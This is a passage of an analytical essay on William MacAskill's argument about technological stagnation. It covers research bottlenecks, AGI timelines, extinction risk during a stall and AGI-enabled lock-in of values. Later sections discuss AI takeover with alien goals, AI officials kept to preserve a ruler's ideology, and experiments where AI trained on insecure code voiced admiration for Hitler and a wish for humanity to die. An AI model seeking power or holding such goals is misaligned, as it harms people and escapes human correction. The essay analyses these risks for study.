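The ranges aren't strictly comparable, but none of them shows whether the true value is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a lower figure by assuming that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the input to AI research. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips would then add only 26 percent to the total research input. The assumption therefore cuts r roughly threefold, to below 1.

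### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an essential input to research or production that AI does not speed up much. In his notes, MacAskill quotes a warning from Aghion and his co-authors that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". How much a bottleneck limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, but at higher values it partly can.

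Tadepalli's model gives the most that AI could add to research if AI labour were unlimited and free but could do only some of the tasks:

largest possible increase in research = (share of tasks left to humans)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do half the tasks and σ is zero, research can at most double, because all the human researchers move to the other half. If AI can do 90 percent, research can increase at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limits rise to about 6-fold and 370-fold.

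These limits matter for MacAskill's argument because AI that does most of research would only postpone stagnation. If AI never learns the last tenth of research tasks and the number of human researchers stays fixed, then with a β of 2, technology could become between 3 and 19 times as advanced before growth fell back to today's rate. That equals 58 to 147 years of progress at 2 percent a year. AGI would get past this particular limit by doing the last tenth as well, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

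In AI research itself, the scarce input may be computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. The estimate depends on whether progress requires experiments as large as the newest models. If it does, σ is about zero, and extra AI researchers achieve little without extra chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden add that growth in computing power has not let companies run more of these very large experiments, because the newest models have grown as well. If so, a shortage of such experiments cannot have held back progress as much as the low estimate of σ implies.

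Charles Jones, whose model of a shrinking population is the mathematical basis for MacAskill's stall, has also studied bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research. Growth is still slower than one might expect, because tasks substitute poorly for one another and human labour improves slowly. Another 2026 paper by Jones also stresses these "weak links". Davidson and his co-authors reply with a model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the formula above, the share of tasks left to humans has to shrink so quickly that the limit keeps rising before the economy reaches it. The two sides agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about the speed of automation.

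Cowen expects a modest effect. In January 2025, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. After forty years, the economy would be a little over a fifth larger than without AI. That is a large gain for such a small change in the growth rate, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

Hammond also objects that a pizzeria that keeps getting more productive eventually runs out of people who want pizza, and that ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. Even rich people have only 24 hours a day to consume things. He also doubts that present institutions could survive growth of 30 percent a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill replies to this kind of objection that he cares about industrial power rather than GDP. If people spent their new wealth on live music, measured growth could be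 slow while the number of factories and AI researchers soared. This is a fair answer on stagnation, which concerns whether humanity can still invent things. Hammond himself expects AI to speed up science a great deal before growth settles down.

The economist Matt Clancy, who ran an innovation programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks what would happen if 100 billion digital scientists handed over blueprints for the next fifty years of technology. He says many countries are already in that position because they are about fifty years behind the United States. They can buy the technology, borrow the money and skip the intermediate steps. Yet even the most successful do not catch up at 20 percent a year, because incentives, politics and many small frictions get in the way. He also notes that researchers cannot test a new drug the way a chess program learns, by playing itself millions of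 times.

MacAskill accepts that greater intelligence cannot speed up some research. He told 80,000 Hours that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years however clever the scientists were. But he expects fields that need little physical work to advance quickly, and he measures progress by the total across fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. He recalled that Bloom and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of research to labour and 20 percent to capital. He thought the best reasons to expect slower change were that AI able to do everything a scientist does might be a long way off, or that governments and the public might hold it back.

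Clancy's comparison is good evidence against growth of 30 percent a year, but much weaker evidence for the stagnation forecast. With a β of 2, research effort has to grow by 4 percent a year to avoid a stall, and a world with AGI could reach that rate even if it fell far short of MacAskill's hopes. Anyone using the comparison to defend the forecast would have to show that some essential part of research can never grow.

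### The dates in the book and the evidence since

MacAskill took his main dates for AGI from a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when there will be enough computing power for AGI by comparing AI systems with brains and with evolution. Her best guess was a 12 to 17 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. More cautious assumptions moved the 50 percent date to 2090, and bolder ones moved it to 2040. MacAskill gave only about a 30 percent chance that growth would accelerate beyond its usual exponential path this century. He put the chance of stagnation at 35 percent, about half of the remaining 70 percent. If the chance of acceleration were 80 percent and stagnation still made up half of the remainder, the chance of stagnation would fall to 10 percent.

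By his later 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He had previously put a lot of weight on the steadiness of past growth, but had since seen people make better predictions by reasoning from the details of AI, solar power and Covid. He also said AI would soon master mathematics, though he wasn't sure how much that would change the world.

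One measure of how fast AI is taking over research is the length of the tasks it can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli reports that for the best models this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. At the recent pace, people would be left with about 16 percent of it after nine months. Davidson's reply to Jones depends on automation spreading this quickly. But the estimate assumes that METR's 96 tasks are typical of AI research, and that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. Work that is hard for other reasons could still be a weak link.

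AI companies also report that AI speeds up their own research, but Tadepalli notes that each company publishes different statistics. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks AI has automated least.

More research does not necessarily produce more ideas. If a typical new paper adds less than an old one did, counting papers overstates how much research has sped up.

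Faster technological progress across the economy will take even longer. Clancy assumes that scientific work normally takes about 20 years to become technology, and longer to spread around the world. On that schedule, productivity growth in 2026 depends mostly on discoveries made before anyone used chatbots for research. AI can raise TFP sooner by helping people do their existing jobs, but that would be a one-time gain unless the help kept improving. Productivity could therefore jump because office work got faster, even if discovery didn't, and a boom in research might not affect the figures for years. A better test would be to repeat Bloom and colleagues' studies of crops and medicine, counting AI systems that do research as part of the research effort. If AI is easing the shortage of researchers, crop yields and life expectancy should eventually rise faster, even if each gain takes more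 research than the last.

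## The risks of stagnating and the risks of escaping through AGI

Synthetic biology shows how a stall in progress could leave humanity with the means to destroy itself but without the defences. In his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said the field could eventually let people create pathogens able to kill everyone on the planet. He also described some early-stage defences. Far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light, might sterilise the air in a room, and if ordinary light bulbs emitted it, they could perhaps stop every pandemic. Laboratories could also screen wastewater around the world for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria. If progress stopped after the pathogens became easy to make but before the defences worked, people might remain vulnerable for centuries.

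### The odds of surviving a stall

If the chance of extinction each year is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. At an annual risk of 0.1 percent, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a stall of a thousand years (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). At 0.01 percent, it would have about a 90 percent chance.

| Annual risk | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
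|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |

MacAskill's estimates fit the first two rows. In endnote 2.22 of *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, leaving aside takeover by AI. At that rate, a thousand-year stall would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of ending civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives engineered pandemics alone a one in thirty chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential this century, and ten centuries at that rate leave a 71 percent chance of survival. For the chance of survival to fall to 37 percent, the risk per century would have to be about ten times MacAskill's upper figure. The risk could be that high, since a stall would probably begin with more dangerous technology than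 people have now, but this is a guess about future weapons.

MacAskill's 35 percent chance of stagnation covers only the period to 2100 and includes growth that has slowed and is merely tending towards zero, so it is not the chance of a stall that lasts for centuries. He writes in the book that a stall could last for centuries or even millennia. In his illustration, someone who gives a 90 percent chance to a stall of a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance to one of ten thousand years should expect it to last more than a thousand years on average (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180).

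Using that average overstates the danger. At an annual risk of 0.1 percent, a stall of 1,180 years would carry a 69 percent chance of extinction. But in MacAskill's illustration the stall probably lasts only 200 years, and the overall chance of extinction is about 26 percent. The average is high mainly because of a one-in-ten chance of a much longer stall, and humanity would almost certainly die out in that case even if the stall were somewhat shorter.

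Uncertainty about the risk itself has a similar effect. In another endnote, MacAskill imagines someone who is 90 percent confident that civilisation has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a century, and 10 percent confident that the chance is 40 percent. The average is about 5 percent. A single collapse should convince this person that the higher figure is probably right, and raise their estimate of the risk per century to 33 percent. Each century without a collapse is evidence for the lower figure, so the chance of ten such centuries in a row is 81 percent, compared with 60 percent if the risk were known to be 5 percent.

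Other forecasters think stagnation is less likely than MacAskill does. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety together put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 percent, with individual answers from 1 to 10 percent. One of them expected a stall to last about 600 years on average, with less than a 2 percent chance of it lasting ten thousand years or more.

The risk would also change during the stall. Knowledge of how to make a weapon can spread even when nobody invents a better one. But research would not stop altogether, and a frightened world could move many of its researchers to defence. Some defences need no invention. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, was one of the great events of the past fifty years. He also favoured requiring dangerous biology laboratories to carry liability insurance.

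A long stall could make it harder to recover from lesser disasters, because a world that kept burning its surface coal would be using up the fuel for a second industrial revolution. MacAskill gives civilisation at least a 95 percent chance of recovering from a catastrophe that sends it back to preindustrial technology, but less than 90 percent if people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. In 2010, the coal left in surface reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than humanity got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980.

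In endnote 7.63, MacAskill calls the risk from a stall "purely additive", because once progress resumes, people still face every technology they would have faced without the stall. If the stall carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and later technologies carry another 10 percent, the chance of surviving both is 81 percent instead of 90. This assumes that the later technologies are just as dangerous after a stall as before it. A civilisation with several centuries to prepare might handle them better, or it might have worse values by then.

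### How a stall might end

MacAskill thinks a stall would eventually end, because it takes only one country to restart sustained progress. In endnote 7.52 of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that without AGI, cultures keep changing, so a culture that restarts growth should emerge sooner or later.

It might do so by having large families. A community of a million people that grew by 2 percent a year would reach a billion in about 350 years. MacAskill mentions the sociologist Rodney Stark's prediction that Mormons would come to rival Muslims and Christians in number, though Stark expected this more through conversion than births. The motive could not be money, because a country would wait hundreds of years before its extra people made it richer. Cloning might be another way to get more researchers. Mu-Ming Poo, who helped to clone macaque monkeys, said in 2018 that there was "technically"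 no barrier to cloning humans.

MacAskill fears a very long stall because the world may become too uniform to produce a society that breaks out of it. Modern secular culture has already influenced some religious groups with high birth rates, and a world government hostile to science could stop anyone from restarting research. But that government would have to suppress research in every country for thousands of years, without the surveillance and automated enforcement that AGI might provide. A stall of a few centuries is therefore much more plausible than one of ten thousand years.

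Whoever restarts growth may have worse values than people have now. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that technological progress depends much less on chance than moral progress does. Someone would have developed the steam engine sooner or later, but humanity could have missed out on the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy. He thinks present values are better than average, so rerunning history would probably produce worse ones. The societies that grow aren't necessarily the kinder ones. In the same interview he said that Athens rewarded intellectual inquiry more than Sparta did, but he writes in his notes to the book that probably about a third of Athenians were slaves.

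### How AGI could make values permanent

Without AGI, even rich and powerful people have struggled to control what happens after they die. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the biggest companies have a half-life of only about ten years, and that foundations tend to become more ordinary as successors replace their exceptional founders. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for up to two hundred years, but he meant it for blacksmiths' apprentices, a purpose that made little sense by the time the last of the money was paid out.

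Because software doesn't die and its owners can copy it exactly, a ruler could design AI officials to hold a particular ideology and keep them forever, with backups in case any failed or changed. MacAskill described a point at which "the rulers of the world are digital rather than biological" and a single ideology dominates the globe. There would then be little reason for values to change, because the regime would have "immortal leaders and no competition".

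AGI could also free rulers from needing other people. Dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a future in which AI does essentially all the work in the economy and runs the armed forces. He compared a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which its owner can use on a nail or on someone's head. A ruler whose armed forces were run by such an AI could ignore public opinion.

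AI might instead take control itself. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that a human brain has to fit inside a skull, while AI can keep gaining computing power and better software. It might quickly go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, and its goals could be alien to people or have no moral value at all. He put the chance of such a takeover at about 3 percent this century, and he was much more worried about humans locking in bad values. He gave the lock-in of values, good or bad, more than an 80 percent chance of happening eventually, provided civilisation lasts, and more than 10 percent this century.

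The weak point is the preservation of goals. An exact copy of an AI keeps its goals but, like Franklin's bequest, cannot adapt. If the AI keeps learning so that it can adapt, its goals may change. In the 2026 interview, MacAskill cited experiments in which researchers trained AI to write insecure computer code and found that it also began to express admiration for Hitler and a desire for humanity to die. Lock-in for millions of years needs AI that can keep learning about a changing world while preserving its goals, which is much harder to build than a backup. However, a ruler could use the original copies to check the later ones, and very capable AI might solve the problem itself.

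AGI may not be the only route to lock-in. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that supporters of a victorious ideology might use anti-ageing technology, cloning or genetic enhancement to make it last. A stalled world could already have some of these technologies, which would make the view of cultural change in endnote 7.52 a little too optimistic. But a human ruler who never aged would still depend on other people.

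### The trade-off

AGI could therefore end the stall, but it could also end the cultural change that lets later generations correct their ancestors' mistakes. A society with terrible values eventually gives way to another during a stall, but may never do so once AGI has locked those values in. Waiting doesn't remove this problem, because a world that recovers from a stall will presumably go on to invent AGI, which could then lock in the values of whichever culture restarted growth.

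Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of ruining the future, through bad lock-in or takeover, and a thousand-year stall has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The stall is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the risk from AGI to below about 22 percent. If the risk from AGI is under 10 percent to begin with, no amount of preparation would make the stall worthwhile.

Slowing AI down differs from stagnating, however. At the same annual risk, a ten-year delay adds only about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, which is worthwhile if it makes AGI even one percentage point safer. MacAskill wrote in the book that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it could help prevent stagnation. On these figures, the danger of stagnation is a good reason to want AGI eventually, but it does little to justify hurrying.

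### Rivalry between great powers

Schliesser thinks the lock-in argument depends on something close to world peace. He points to a premise in a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that MacAskill cites. The premise is that an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser considers it "utopian" to expect such an agreement from great powers, especially under the strain of climate change.

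But the premise he quotes gives only one set of conditions under which lock-in would last, and others might also be enough. Conquest is an obvious candidate, and Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values came from it. A country that got far enough ahead in AI might not need anyone's agreement. MacAskill also says his 80 percent estimate does not assume a single value system, so several powers could each fix their own values at home.

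Schliesser's objection is stronger against the version MacAskill gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which required a regime with no competition. A state with rivals has to adapt or risk defeat, so its values are not secure until it can defend itself permanently. MacAskill thinks settling space would eventually make this possible, because outsiders would find a settled solar system very hard to conquer. If different groups settled different systems first, they could preserve a diversity of values for a very long time. He worries that one group will take control before then.

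Schliesser also argues that technology need not make values more uniform. Writing, which MacAskill says let ideas influence society for thousands of years, also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. Schliesser would rather look for institutions that prevent empires. He points out that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, which MacAskill admires as a time of open debate, flourished during the Warring States period. MacAskill partly agrees about institutions. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he favours strong treaties on a few global problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, without a world government that imposes one vision of society.

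A balance of power would keep any one great power from locking in its values, but the rivalry also makes the powers more likely to destroy each other. MacAskill thinks most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers.

### MacAskill's later work

By 2025, MacAskill was more concerned that progress would come too fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse that year, is about a period in which AI rapidly accelerates research. He compared the problem to a medieval king having to go from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while still coming to terms with the news that his god does not exist. In a stall, people live with dangerous technology for centuries, but an explosion might give them only months to understand it. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody had a vision of how humans should live alongside trillions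 of AI beings, and that even he, a moral philosopher, had "no clue" what a good society of that kind would look like.

His next major work, *Better Futures*, which Forethought published in August 2025, separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80 percent, but expects the future, if it does, to be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, the expected value of the future would be 8 percent of the best feasible value (0.8 × 0.1). Guaranteeing survival would raise it only to 10 percent, while making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80 percent.

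This way of thinking makes lock-in look worse than a stall. A thousand-year stall with a 10 percent risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future by a tenth, while locking in values that make the future half as good lowers it by half. MacAskill already held this view in 2022, when he put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 percent of the best possible future and concluded that improving the future had over a hundred times more potential than prolonging it. He had since changed his estimate of how soon AGI would arrive, and therefore of how soon people might have to deal with lock-in.

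Some longtermists might still worry more that nobody will ever build AGI. If humanity needs AGI to settle other solar systems, protect itself from natural disasters and cure most diseases, never building it would mean losing nearly everything the future could contain. This would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if people lived on comfortably for a long time.

The argument is sound if the loss is permanent, but a temporary delay would do very little harm by comparison. MacAskill estimates that Earth may stay habitable for humans for another five hundred million years, and a thousand-year stall would take up 0.0002 percent of that time. Extinction during the stall would matter far more than the lost time. For the loss to be permanent, every culture would have to refuse or fail to build AGI for as long as humanity lasted. Someone would probably have to enforce that refusal.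 This enforcement would itself be a kind of lock-in, which, according to MacAskill, would be hard to maintain without AGI.

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill focused on the character of AI systems. He expects people to leave more and more of their decisions to AI advisers, and noted that a handful of companies currently decide how those advisers behave. This could entrench values without a conquest or an agreement between great powers. He thought most of the benefit of working on AI character would come in scenarios where AI behaves as its makers intend. Similarly, in 2022 he had worried more about bad human values than about AI takeover.

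MacAskill wants AI to help people reflect on their values without pressing a particular moral theory on them. He takes seriously the opposing view that AI should simply follow instructions. On that view, a system with no goals of its own has no reason to seek power, and any attempt at manipulation would be a clear warning sign. But he suspects that AI trained on the writings of people with goals may acquire goals anyway, in which case it would be better to give it benign ones, such as keeping power widely distributed. He thinks this should be tested by experiment. If AI advisers can help people change their minds, some of the moral change he expects during a stall could continue after AGI arrives.
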